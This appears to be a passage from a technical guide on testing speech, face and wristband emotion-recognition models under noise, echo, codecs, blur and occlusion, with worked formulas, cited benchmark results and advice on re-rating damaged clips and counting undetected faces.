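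The same mistake affects tests that search for a damaging noise. Jaiswal ran an algorithm that tries one noise after another until a model's answer changes. Within five tries, it changed a wav2vec 2.0 model's arousal answer for 22% of clips when it could use any damage, but for only 11% when it could use only damage that preserves the perceived emotion. In some of the extra cases, the answer may have been right to change. The model still has real weaknesses, since echo lowered its arousal UAR to 0.35 even though few listeners thought echo changed the emotion.

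### Re-rating a sample

A team can check its own conditions by having new raters judge a sample of the damaged clips:

1. Draw clips evenly from every label, and produce each one at every severity in the plan.
2. Recruit new raters for the damaged versions and the undamaged one. Nobody should hear two versions of the same clip.
3. Ask the question that the original raters answered, and include a few unintelligible clips to catch people who aren't listening.
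4. For each version, calculate how often the new ratings match the original label, and how often two raters of the same clip agree with each other.
5. Compare both figures with those for the undamaged clips, using a margin chosen in advance.

The undamaged clips are necessary because people disagree about those too. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a set of generated portraits on which pairs of psychology experts reached an average weighted kappa of only 0.20 over 40 emotions. A team that required 80% agreement on damaged portraits would reject every condition and blame the damage for disagreement that already existed. The order of the clips also matters. Jaiswal found that raters gave unstressed speakers a mean arousal of 3.61 when they heard the clips in random order and 3.79 when they heard them in conversation order. If the original raters heard whole dialogues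 and the new ones hear shuffled clips, ratings can change even without damage.

Original labels can also be wrong. Lévêque, Villoteau and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Robustness of Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, had people judge 84 face photographs, each in one undamaged and nine damaged versions. For 19 of the faces, the majority disagreed with the dataset's label on all ten versions. A team testing a model should correct or remove such items before testing the effects of damage.

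For the agreement between raters, Lévêque and colleagues use the share of rater pairs who chose the same emotion. If n people rate a clip and n₁, n₂ and so on choose each emotion,

pair agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose ten people rate each version of one angry clip, with these invented counts.

| Version | Angry | Neutral | Sad | Happy | Match with label | Pair agreement |
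|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Background talk at 0 dB | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Slowed to 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

Raters match the label less often after either kind of damage. With background talk, they also stop agreeing with each other, so the noise has hidden the emotion. They agree about the slowed clip as much as before, but they agree on sadness, so the edit has changed the emotion.

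One clip is too little evidence, so the team does this for 60 clips from different speakers, which gives 600 ratings per version. It will keep the original labels if the match falls by less than 10 percentage points.

| Version | Ratings that match the label | Mean pair agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 432 (72%) | 0.58 | Baseline |
| Background talk at 10 dB | 420 (70%) | 0.56 | Keep the label |
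| Background talk at 0 dB | 306 (51%) | 0.37 | Use a spread of probabilities |
| Slowed to 0.75 | 288 (48%) | 0.55 | Drop the condition |

At 10 dB the match falls by 2 points. If the drop varies between clips with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average drop over 60 clips is 15 / √60 = 1.9, and the 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to +2. The whole interval is above −10, so the label is kept. For the other two versions, suppose the whole interval is below −10.

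The team keeps the loud background talk, because it happens in real use. Dropping the slowed clips loses little, because slowing a whole clip doesn't imitate anything that happens to a phone's microphone. The team then turns the ratings into probabilities, so the angry clip's target becomes 0.4 angry, 0.3 neutral, 0.2 sad and 0.1 happy. A model's error can be measured as half the sum of the absolute differences from the target. A model that outputs 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 has an error of 0.10. A model that outputs 0.97 for anger and 0.01 for each of the others has an error of 0.57, although both answer "angry" and would get the same mark under the original label. Ten raters give only rough probabilities, since a share of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.15. With about 50 raters per image, the number Lévêque and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.07.

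These four versions need 2,400 ratings, which take ten hours of listening at 15 seconds each. That is a small effort compared with the harm of rejecting a good model because of a wrong label.

### People and networks on damaged faces

Human ratings also show whether a failure is due to the model or to the damaged recording. For object recognition, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) argues that a distorted image may be inherently hard to recognise if people also fail on it, but that the network has room to improve if they succeed.

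Lévêque and colleagues applied this to faces from FER-2013, a set of small web images of 48 by 48 pixels. They added blur, Gaussian noise or salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) at three strengths. Over all 840 images, the majority answer of their 1,051 participants matched the dataset's label 63% of the time. Two open-source networks, RMN and DeepFace, scored 26% and 33%, and both reached 52% after further training on distorted images. Excluding the 19 doubtful faces raises the human score to 82%.

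The gap between people and networks was clearest under salt-and-pepper noise. At its lowest strength, human accuracy stayed around 70% while RMN fell from 46% to 20%, so the expression was still visible but the network failed to recognise it. Gaussian noise lowered human accuracy more, which makes a network's errors at the highest strength harder to interpret. People had trouble recognising fear throughout, with a recall of only 22%, so a low score for fear on these images is weak evidence against any model.

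In a newer comparison, *Facial emotion recognition from feature loss media*, Dube, Sannasi and colleagues (2026) reduced face images to a few mathematical components and let participants add more until they felt sure of the emotion. People reached 85% accuracy with three components. A convolutional network needed at least twelve to reach 80%, and was as accurate as people at medium and high resolution. Participants chose when to answer, so the 85% may come mostly from easy faces. Still, in both experiments people could read expressions in some damaged images that networks could not, so damage of that kind is a fair test of a model.

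### Cues that people miss

A model might in principle detect an emotion that human listeners can't hear through the noise, and re-rating would then replace a label that the model had correctly recovered. In object recognition, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* found that networks trained on one exact distortion consistently beat people on it. But the same networks did very badly on other distortions, which suggests that they had learned that distortion rather than a better way of recognising objects in general.

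Jaiswal's results for valence look similar. Across all damage, training on the same types of noise raised the UAR from 0.38 to 0.59, but training on other types raised it only to 0.42. If the network had found a cue to valence that survives noise, much more of the gain should have carried over from one type of noise to another. A tester who suspects a real cue can test the model on a type of noise it wasn't trained on, and score it against both the original labels and the new ratings. A high score on the original labels is useful evidence of one if the damage only covered the voice, but weak evidence if the tester altered the voice itself, because nobody ever spoke the sentence that way.

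The objection is strongest for stress. Jaiswal had people rate recordings of the same speakers when stressed and when not. With the clips in random order, mean arousal was 3.63 for stressed speech and 3.61 for unstressed, and mean valence was 5.27 and 5.26. The raters weren't asked about stress directly, but their ratings didn't distinguish the two conditions. Classifiers could distinguish them, and worked best from audio and body signals while people were speaking. Thermal and body signals were informative even when people were silent and a listener would have nothing to judge.

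Asking observers to re-rate the recordings can't check labels of this kind. If they hear no stress in the clean clip, their judgement that the damaged one sounds the same doesn't show that the stress is still there. Their ratings of arousal also differed from the speakers' own by about two points on average. Faces may not help either, since Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, describe the match between feelings and facial expressions as still debated.

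A self-reported stress label can stay, because damaging the recording afterwards doesn't change what the wearer felt. The team still needs to check whether the signal contains any evidence of that stress. For a wristband, they can compare the heart rates calculated from the damaged and undamaged pulse signals. If the two no longer agree, a missed stress episode may be due to lost information rather than a poor classifier. Adding noise to a quiet recording doesn't fully imitate real conditions, because a loud room can itself make the wearer stressed.

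## Testing speech models with noise, echo and poor phone lines

Once a team knows which kinds of damage leave the labels correct, it can apply them to the test clips. Added noise is the most common kind, and small choices in how the team mixes it in can change how hard the test is.

### Mixing noise at a chosen level

The tester first computes the power of each signal, which is the mean of its squared samples. With Ps for the speech, Pn for the noise and a target SNR in decibels, the tester multiplies the noise by

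g = √(Ps / (Pn × 10^(SNR/10)))

and adds it to the speech, sample by sample. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01 and the noise 0.0025.

| Target SNR | Speech power divided by noise power | Gain g |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 0.63 |
| 5 dB | 3.16 | 1.12 |

Silence in a clip distorts the signal-to-noise ratio. If someone speaks for only half of a six-second clip, the average power is half the power during speech. The formula then makes the noise 3 dB too quiet, so a "10 dB" test runs at 13 dB while the person is talking. The error is 10 × log₁₀(1/f), where f is the share of the clip that contains speech, so it reaches 6 dB when speech fills only a quarter of the clip. If sad speakers pause more than angry ones, the test is therefore easier for sad clips. Computing the signal power Ps only over the stretches that a voice-activity detector marks as speech corrects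 this.

A short noise causes the opposite error. If a cough lasts half a second and the tester averages its power over all six seconds, the average is 12 times too small. The formula then makes the cough 10.8 dB louder than intended, so at a nominal signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB the cough is slightly louder than the speech. Measuring the cough's power only while it lasts avoids this error.

Clips used as clean speech already contain some noise. If an MSP-Podcast clip is at the corpus's 15 dB SNR limit, adding noise at 20 dB gives a true SNR of about 13.8 dB, and most of the noise was already in the clip.

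Adding noise makes a clip louder, and loudness is a cue to arousal. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), which tests speech recognisers, scales every damaged clip back to its original average level. This turns the speech down by 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, and by 3 dB at an SNR of 0 dB. Testing the model on a clean clip turned down by the same amount shows how much of the change in predictions comes from the volume alone.

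Lian and colleagues made their noisy test set by adding only recordings of other people talking, at 5 to 10 dB. They avoided music because it might change the emotion of the clip, and sounds such as thunder or a pleasant breeze because these can convey emotions themselves. Jaiswal's listeners mostly ignored rain, so excluding such sounds may be unnecessary. A single clear voice in the background adds a second person's words and emotion. If the model reports that person's emotion, it has made a different mistake from failing to pick up the speaker through the noise. Mixing several voices into a babble reduces this problem, and a separate test with one voice can measure it.

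### Echo, phone lines and microphones

To add echo, testers use a room's impulse response, which records how the room responds to a very short click. It contains the direct sound followed by the reflections. Convolution replaces each speech sample with a copy of the impulse response, scaled by that sample, and adds up the overlapping copies:

y[n] = h[0] × x[n] + h[1] × x[n − 1] + h[2] × x[n − 2] + …

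Here x is the original speech, h is the impulse response and y is the resulting clip. The original speech should have almost no echo, or the clip will contain the echo of two rooms.

The usual measure of a room's echo is RT60, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB. With an RT60 of half a second, sound falls by only 12 dB in a tenth of a second, so a short pause after a loud vowel never becomes quiet. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* uses measured room responses in three RT60 bands, 0.2 to 0.4, 0.45 to 0.7 and 0.85 to 1.3 seconds. In that study, strong echo raised the word error rate of some recognisers, while noise at 10 dB had little effect. Echo can therefore damage a transcript as well as the sound.

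Derington and colleagues imitate a poor phone line in three steps. They even out loud and soft passages with a compressor, encode the result with a narrow-band phone codec, and add hiss. A codec reduces the data needed to store or send sound, and a narrow-band one discards everything above about 4,000 Hz. The compressor may harm predictions of arousal as much as the codec does, because it reduces the difference between a raised voice and a normal one.

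Newer codecs use neural networks. *AffectCodec* (2026) measures the damage from these with an emotion degradation rate:

degradation = (F1 before − F1 after) / F1 before × 100%

A fall in F1 from 0.60 to 0.54 is a degradation of 10%. The codec in that paper learned from an existing emotion model. Scoring it with the same model would be circular, so the reported rate is an average over three separate classifiers. Another paper with the same short title, *AffectCodec* (2026), found that on one English corpus the coded speech scored higher than the original. It attributes this to the codec removing recording artefacts and differences between channels. A codec can therefore raise or lower scores, so a team needs to test the one its product uses.

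Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the recorder, which cuts off the peaks of the waveform. Derington and colleagues clip 0.1% to 0.3% of the samples in each recording, or 96 to 288 samples in a six-second recording. The proportion doesn't depend on how loud the recording is, but a real microphone has a fixed limit and clips shouting far more than murmuring. To imitate a real microphone, the tester can amplify every recording by the same amount and cut off the peaks at the same level.

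Researchers don't need to simulate recording conditions if they have parallel recordings, in which several devices capture the same speech at once. The National Speech Corpus of Singapore English contains speech recorded simultaneously with a headset, a phone and a boundary microphone, which sits on a flat surface such as a table. Derington and colleagues compared predictions for 5,000 headset clips with predictions for the same speech from the other two devices. The words and the speaker's emotion are identical, so any change in the prediction comes from the device, its distance from the speaker or the room. The clips have no emotion labels, so the test can't show which prediction was right.

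### Eleven models under the same tests

Derington and colleagues applied 340 robustness checks to eleven models: nine transformers, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. All eleven predict arousal, dominance and valence, and each has a counterpart that classifies speech as angry, happy, sad or neutral. The test suite also includes 1,689 checks of correctness and fairness.

For labelled clips, they measured the change in UAR for categories, or in CCC for dimensions. They also measured the share of unchanged predictions, which doesn't require labels. A dimensional prediction counts as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.3 points on the raters' seven-point scale. The table gives their example thresholds.

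| Test | What changes | Largest fall in UAR or CCC | Smallest unchanged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Babble, music, environmental or white noise at 20 dB; one cough or sneeze at 10 dB | 0.05 | 90% |
| Low-quality phone | Compressor, phone codec and hiss | 0.05 | 50% |
| Recording device | Headset replaced by phone or boundary microphone | Not measured | 80% |
| Simulated recording | Impulse responses from other rooms or positions | Not measured | 80% |
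| Small changes | Ten subtle edits, such as a 1 or 2 dB change in volume | Not measured | 95% |
| Spectral tilt | Low or high frequencies boosted | 0.02 for UAR, 0.05 for CCC | 80% |

The paper's text probably swaps the frequency ranges of two filters used in the small-change tests. It lists a low-pass filter at 50 to 150 Hz, which would remove most of the speech, and a high-pass filter at 6,500 to 7,500 Hz. Anyone copying these tests should check the filter settings in the code.

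No model passed every test. In the next table, "w2v2" stands for wav2vec 2.0, "L" for a large model and "b" for a smaller one. The pass rates are averages over the four prediction tasks.

| Model | Audio used in pretraining | Robustness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| w2v2-L-robust | English audiobooks, volunteers' recordings, telephone calls | 69% |
| wavlm | Mixed English speech, including audiobooks | 67% |
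| w2v2-L-vox | Parliamentary speech in 23 languages | 66% |
| hubert-L | English audiobooks | 65% |
| data2vec | English audiobooks | 58% |
| w2v2-L-xls-r | Speech in 128 languages, some of it by telephone | 48% |
| w2v2-L | English audiobooks | 46% |
| w2v2-b | English audiobooks | 45% |
| hubert-b | English audiobooks | 43% |
| CNN14 | None | 31% |
| axlstm | General audio, including speech | 26% |

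Most of the models failed more than half of the background-noise tests. Coughs, sneezes and white noise did the most harm, and coughs and sneezes both pushed category predictions towards happiness. The white noise was weak, at a hundredth of the speech's power, but the tests were also strict, requiring 90% of predictions to stay the same. The ranking of the models also depends on which output is tested. The model with the best average passed only 53% of the robustness tests for valence, while data2vec passed 65%.

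Pretraining on telephone speech may explain why w2v2-L-robust came first. Phone calls lack high frequencies and contain codec artefacts and line noise, so a network trained on them has to learn cues that remain in degraded audio. The same architecture pretrained only on audiobooks passed 46%, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of phone calls, because the robust version also learned from volunteers' recordings made with many different microphones.

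The result for w2v2-L-xls-r also complicates this explanation, because it passed only 48% although its pretraining data also had some telephone speech, whereas w2v2-L-vox passed 66% without any. Derington and colleagues suggest that the problem was imbalance. The telephone speech covered only 17 African and Asian languages, so the model may have learned to associate phone quality with those languages. Varied recording conditions within each language may therefore help more than telephone speech itself, but a comparison of eleven models that differ in several ways can't confirm this.

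### How much accuracy noise costs

The noise in those tests was mostly mild. Lian and colleagues trained small classifiers on features from clean speech and tested them on noisy speech, at signal-to-noise ratios down to 5 dB. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, in which common emotions count for more, averaged over several Chinese and English test sets.

| Features | Clean | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB |
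|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-large | 66.6 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| Whisper-large | 65.2 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 57.9 |
| WavLM-large | 65.1 | 59.2 | 57.3 | 53.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0-large | 59.0 | 56.2 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| data2vec-base | 58.2 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| eGeMAPS | 45.9 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.2 |

Whisper, a speech recogniser, scored about the same as WavLM on clean speech but almost five points higher at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. Lian and colleagues attribute this advantage to the wide range of recording conditions in Whisper's training data. The score for eGeMAPS, a set of hand-designed measures such as pitch and loudness, fell the least, but only because it was already low on clean speech.

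They also trained the Whisper classifier on noisy speech. Training at 10 dB raised its score at 5 dB from 57.9 to 60.5. Training at 5 dB helped less there and lowered the score at 15 dB from 62.9 to 61.5, which contradicts their description of noise training as a consistent improvement. A team that adds noise to its training data should therefore check that performance in mild noise hasn't dropped.

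Noise affects some emotional cues more than others. In *Pre-trained Model Representations and Their Robustness Against Noise for Speech Emotion Analysis*, Mitra, Kowtha and colleagues (2023) added simulated echo and household-appliance noise (0 to 10 dB) to MSP-Podcast clips. Each cell gives the CCC for models trained on speech without added noise or echo, first on the original clips and then on the altered ones.

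| Input to the model | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and spectrum | 0.71 → 0.45 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| HuBERT features | 0.74 → 0.52 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| BERT features from an automatic transcript | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| Speech and transcript features combined | 0.75 → 0.53 | 0.66 → 0.59 |

At these noise levels, the recogniser still transcribes enough words to predict valence, but the noise badly degrades the tone of voice that conveys arousal. A model can therefore look robust in a valence test even if its arousal predictions have failed. The recognisers also made more transcription errors on speech with high arousal, high valence or low dominance, even without added noise. When Mitra and colleagues added noisy clips to the training data, the HuBERT model's arousal score in the worst noise rose from 0.52 to 0.64, but the transcript model's performance hardly changed.

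In two studies from 2025, the effect of noise varied widely with the model and the data. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, trained 43 audio models on clean MSP-Podcast speech and tested them with city noise at 0 dB. The best model's UAR fell from 0.609 to 0.546, where chance is 0.25. Tiwari, Chakraborty and Kopparapu (2025), in *Emotion-Disentangled Embedding Alignment for Noise-Robust and Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on eGeMAPS features to separate high from low arousal in IEMOCAP. The classifier's F1 fell from 77.7 to between 51 and 53, close to chance, with five everyday noises at levels from 0 to 20 dB. Their own noise-robust method added between 1.5 and 3.9 points in noise but remained far below its clean score of 80.1.

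Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's score in noise and its year or size. The models' ranking in noise closely matched their ranking on clean speech, with a correlation of 0.953. This close match seems to conflict with Derington and colleagues' finding that models with equal clean scores can differ widely in robustness. But ten of the 43 models had failed to learn the task and scored exactly at chance on clean speech. They would be at the bottom of both rankings, which raises the correlation.

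### When the answer stays the same

Audio language models combine an audio encoder with a large language model and answer questions about a recording. In some published results, they appear almost unaffected by noise. *AudioJudge* (2025) used GPT-4o-Audio to compare spoken chatbot replies and added white noise at signal-to-noise ratios down to 1 dB. Between 73% and 93% of the model's verdicts stayed the same, depending on the verdict, compared with 33% expected if the noise destroyed all the information. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on questions about emotion and other topics. Both models maintained their performance down to 0 dB but got much worse below that.

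These experiments mainly measure stability. Mousavi and colleagues compare each model's answer to a noisy clip with its answer to the clean version. *SEE* (2026), a noise study of three audio language models, also measures the change in output instead of accuracy. A model that always answers "neutral" would get a perfect stability score. Suppose a model classifies 100 clips with these results.

| | Right in noise | Wrong in noise |
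|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean clip | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong on the clean clip | 2 | 38 |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 52%. If 34 of the 38 clips in the last cell get the same wrong emotion both times, 84% of predictions are unchanged, but 40% of those are wrong. Accuracy can also stay the same while many predictions change, if noise corrects as many as it spoils. Results should therefore include both accuracy and the share of unchanged predictions wherever labels exist.

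Reliance on words is one cause of stable errors. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested six audio language models and found that accuracy dropped sharply when they had to judge emotion from sound alone. If someone says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, a model that relies on the words will give the same wrong answer until the noise is loud enough to hide them. A tester can check for this with clips whose wording is neutral or conflicts with the tone.

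Reliance on words also makes background speech riskier than white noise. Mousavi and colleagues added a synthetic voice repeating a wrong answer, no louder than the original recording. On questions about animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%. A television in the background could have a similar effect on an emotion model, so noise tests should include other people saying emotional things. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones need their own tests.

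### Removing noise before recognition

Speech enhancement is meant to remove noise from a recording before the emotion model receives it. The enhanced recording may sound better to people but make the model less accurate, because enhancement can also remove emotional cues.

Chen, Hirschberg and Tsao (2023), in *Noise Robust Speech Emotion Recognition with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Adapting Speech Enhancement*, put an enhancer in front of a HuBERT emotion model trained on clean speech. It generally helped on speech with noise at 8 and 12 dB but hurt on the original clips. Their solution compares the spectrograms of the original and enhanced sound and turns the similarity into a score, S, between 0 and 1. The emotion model then receives a mixture:

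input = S × original + (1 − S) × enhanced

If the enhancer changes little, S is close to 1 and the model gets mostly the original sound. This system did best on emotion categories and valence, but was less effective on arousal and dominance. The authors suggest that the enhancer weakened the cues for both by making the speech quieter as it removed noise.

*Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025) similarly found that enhancing noisy clinical recordings improved most quality measures for several anonymisation methods but didn't consistently improve detection of suicide risk. One suggested reason is that enhancement removed information along with the noise.

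Several microphones can help because they let the system use the direction of the sound. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) separated overlapping speakers this way in *Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement for Cocktail Party Speech Emotion Recognition*, and recognized emotions consistently better than with the single-microphone methods they tried. Their mixtures were artificial, so a device with several microphones still needs to be tested in a real room.

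A fair test of an enhancer compares results with it on and off, for both clean and noisy clips. A team that reports results only for noisy clips will miss the harm to clean recordings, which may be most of what the product receives. The team also needs to know whether the phone suppresses noise before the app gets the sound, because if it does, the model will receive speech that has been enhanced twice.

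### Testing with no speech at all

A speech model can also receive sound when nobody is talking. A classifier with four emotions will still choose one of them, and a user who sees the displayed emotion change as a bus goes past will stop trusting the product. The test is simple:

1. Take the noise recordings from the mixing test and remove any that contain voices.
2. Run them through the whole system without speech, at the same levels as in the mixing test.
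3. Add some completely silent clips.
4. Count how often the system outputs an emotion, and which one.

The last count can help explain errors on noisy speech. If a model usually labels traffic noise alone as "angry", the same noise may also shift its predictions for neutral speech towards anger.

The score S can be used to filter out input without speech. With a threshold of 0.6, Chen, Hirschberg and Tsao distinguished noisy speech from background noise with over 90% accuracy. Whether this is enough depends on how often the product records when nobody is speaking. If 60 of the stress app's 84 daily decisions involve no speech and the filter wrongly passes 10% of them, the app gets six meaningless voice readings a day. The filter will also classify a noise as clean speech if the enhancer can't remove it. A television is a likely example, so the test should include one as a separate condition,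 with the wearer silent.

Audio language models can fail this test more convincingly, by inventing reasons for their answers. At −20 dB, where the recording is almost pure noise, and in complete silence, Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds that weren't there, while Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it couldn't hear anything. Mousavi and colleagues had another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each explanation matched the one for the clean clip. A lower score is better for silent audio, because an explanation of someone's emotion should change when the voice is gone. On the emotion questions with silent audio, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.10 and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 2.64.

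## Testing face and wristband models with degraded signals

Blur or darkness can cause both the face detector and the classifier that labels the expression in the cropped face to fail, but many tests evaluate only the classifier.

### Counting the faces that the detector misses

Suppose a tester darkens 1,000 photographs. The detector finds 800 faces and misses 200, and the classifier gets 640 of the 800 right. The classifier is 80% correct on the faces it receives, but the whole system is right on only 64% of the photographs:

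accuracy on all images = detection rate × accuracy on detected faces

A tester who excludes the 200 undetected faces reports 80%. Degrading the images further can raise that figure, because the faces the detector still finds tend to be the easy ones.

Yang, Wang and colleagues measured both rates for five commercial services in *Benchmarking commercial emotion detection systems using realistic distortions of facial image datasets*. They took 838 posed photographs showing seven expressions and made 21,788 damaged versions that imitate poor smartphone pictures. The results describe old versions of these services, but they show what happens when a detector fails. With the picture rotated 45° clockwise, Microsoft's service found 5.1% of the faces and was right on 4.2% of all images. It was right on about 82% of the faces it found, compared with 85% on upright pictures, so leaving out the undetected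 faces would make rotation look almost harmless.

Leaving them out can also reverse a comparison. These are the results for photographs made 75% brighter, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Service | Faces found | Correct, out of all images | Correct, out of faces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.0% | 45.2% | 48% |
| Face++ | 53.0% | 22.4% | 42% |
| Affectiva | 12.2% | 7.0% | 57% |
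| Baidu | 5.6% | 3.8% | 68% |
| Microsoft | 0.8% | 0.5% | about 60% |

Amazon was by far the most useful service on these pictures, but by the last column it comes fourth.

Detectors often fail in ordinary recordings too. In *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software*, the commercial program FaceReader found a face in only about 25% of video from head-mounted cameras. Likely reasons included poor light, blur, and cropped or blocked faces. Earlier research had excluded recordings that the program couldn't analyse, in effect dropping the undetected faces. *Baseline CNN structure analysis for facial expression recognition* (2016) also dropped undetected faces from its training data, after its detector had found only 68.53% of the faces.

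The number of frames in which a face is found depends heavily on the detector. *Exploration of factors affecting webcam-based automated gaze coding* compared two programs on the same webcam recordings. One found a face in 99.9% of frames and the other in 46.4%. The weaker program did worse when the face was off centre or tilted, when the light didn't come from the front, and when the participants were in Japan. The frames in which such a detector finds a face are therefore not a representative sample of the recordings.

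The tester also needs to know what the product does when it finds no face. According to *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, FaceReader outputs an emotion anyway, which makes its detection rate impossible to measure directly. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* describes two error codes in Baby FaceReader 9, the version for infants. One means that the program found no face, and the other that it found a face but couldn't fit its model well enough. The second occurs when the image is poor, the head is turned by more than 30° or more than 25% of the face is covered. Logging the two codes separately shows the team whether to repair face detection or model fitting.

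Counting an undetected face as an error is harsh on a product that can withhold an answer, since no answer may do less harm than a wrong one. Results should therefore give the detection rate, the accuracy on detected faces, and the accuracy with undetected faces counted as errors.

### Blur, poor light and half a face

The next table gives the accuracy of the five services on all images, in percent.

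| Damage | Amazon | Baidu | Face++ | Microsoft | Affectiva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 95.8 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 67.0 |
| Strong blur | 83.2 | 52.2 | 75.1 | 41.8 | 33.5 |
| Strong noise | 52.4 | 54.7 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 5.6 |
| 75% darker | 30.6 | 36.5 | 24.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| Top half of the face cut off | 54.9 | 58.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom half of the face cut off | 20.4 | 29.4 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

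Baidu's service was the best on clean pictures and Microsoft's was the best on noisy ones, but blur lowered Baidu's score by 44 points and Microsoft's by about as much. A team that tested only one kind of damage could easily choose the wrong service.

Under strong blur, every service except Affectiva still found all the faces, so their errors came from classifying the emotions. With the bottom half of the face missing, Amazon and Face++ still found over 99% of faces, but their accuracy was not far above the 14% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell less when the top half was missing, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the services relied mainly on the lower face. The test plan should therefore include a separate condition for a phone held too high, which cuts off the chin.

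Testers need a severity scale that works across images. For blur, they should state the radius as a share of the face's width, because a radius of 10 pixels barely changes a face 1,000 pixels wide but destroys one 50 pixels wide.

Darkening every pixel also understates how much a dim room degrades the image. In low light, a real camera amplifies the weak signal, which adds noise, and keeps the shutter open longer, which blurs movement. The stress app's "dim room" condition should combine darkening, noise and motion blur.

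### Covered faces and turned heads

Testers usually cover a face by drawing something over it. *EmojiHeroVR* (2024), which describes a game that reads players' expressions under a virtual-reality headset, located the face in ordinary photographs and drew a black rectangle where the headset would be. A model trained on such images correctly classified the expressions of 55% of covered faces from another dataset. This procedure doesn't test whether the detector can find a covered face, because the detector runs before the rectangle is drawn. To test a whole product, the tester has to save the covered picture and run the product on it, starting with the detector.

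Pasted face masks also don't move with the face. A real mask rises with a broad smile and stretches when the mouth opens in surprise, as *Masked Face Emotion Recognition Based on Facial Landmarks and Deep Learning Approaches* points out. A pasted mask therefore hides cues that a camera would pick up from a real one. People may also change their expressions when they wear a real mask.

Masking faces reduces recognition accuracy much more for some emotions than for others. In *Leaving Some Facial Features Behind* (2024), networks trained on masked FER-2013 faces were about 60% less accurate on happiness than networks trained on the originals, but only about 10% less accurate on fear. Fear is hard to recognise in these images even without a mask, so its accuracy may have had less room to fall.

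Measuring how much a face covering lowers accuracy requires testing the same faces with and without it. *An automatic improved facial expression recognition for masked faces* reports 86.65% accuracy without masks and 66% to 71% with them, but the unmasked dataset has seven emotions and the masked one has three, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of masks alone. Real covered faces are still useful for checking whether the test is realistic. *Point Adversarial Self Mining* (2020) uses two subsets of RAF-DB for this, one with covered faces and one with turned heads.

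Rotating a picture imitates a tilted phone but not a turned head, which hides one side of the face. *Py-Feat*, which presents an open-source face-analysis toolbox, tested it on photographs of 12 people taken from 0°, 15°, 30° and 45°. The toolbox generally recognized individual facial movements less well as the angle increased. Recognition of most movements stayed fairly good, but it dropped sharply at 45° for four, including the pull at the corners of the lips that makes a smile.

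### RAF-DB-C and RAF-DB-P

Two public test sets apply a standard list of damages to the test photographs of RAF-DB. MIVIA's *Facial emotion recognition in the wild* (2020) describes both. RAF-DB-C has 18 corruptions, each at five severities:

- four kinds of blur, from poor focus to movement;
- two kinds of sensor noise;
- seven digital or optical faults, including JPEG compression, pixelation, dirt on the lens, and changes of brightness and contrast;
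- five mixtures, such as a dark, low-contrast image with noise or motion blur.

The researchers trained every network on undamaged RAF-DB photographs and used VGG, an older network, as the baseline. For each corruption, they averaged a model's error rate over the five severities and divided it by VGG's. A second measure uses only the increase in error:

relative corruption error = (model's damaged error − its clean error) / (VGG's damaged error − VGG's clean error)

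Each measure is then averaged over the 18 corruptions. If a model's error rises from 10% to 25% while VGG's rises from 15% to 25%, both end at the same error, but the model's relative corruption error is 15/10 = 1.5 because its error rose by 15 points and VGG's by 10.

RAF-DB-P tests the stability of predictions by turning each photograph into sequences of 30 frames that change a little at a time, using ten perturbations such as rotation, shifting or brightening. The flip probability is the share of the 29 pairs of neighbouring frames in which the predicted emotion changes. Three changes in a sequence give a flip probability of 0.10, and in a live product the user would see them as a flickering label.

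| Model | Mean relative corruption error | Flip rate compared with VGG |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SENet | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| DenseNet | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| ARM | 1.44 | 1.35 |

ARM had the best published accuracy on RAF-DB at the time. Its error rose from 8.05% on clean photographs to 23.9% on damaged ones. That was still lower than VGG's 26.4%, although ARM lost more accuracy than VGG did. Blur was the hardest kind of damage for all the networks, probably because they rely on fine detail, which blur removes first.

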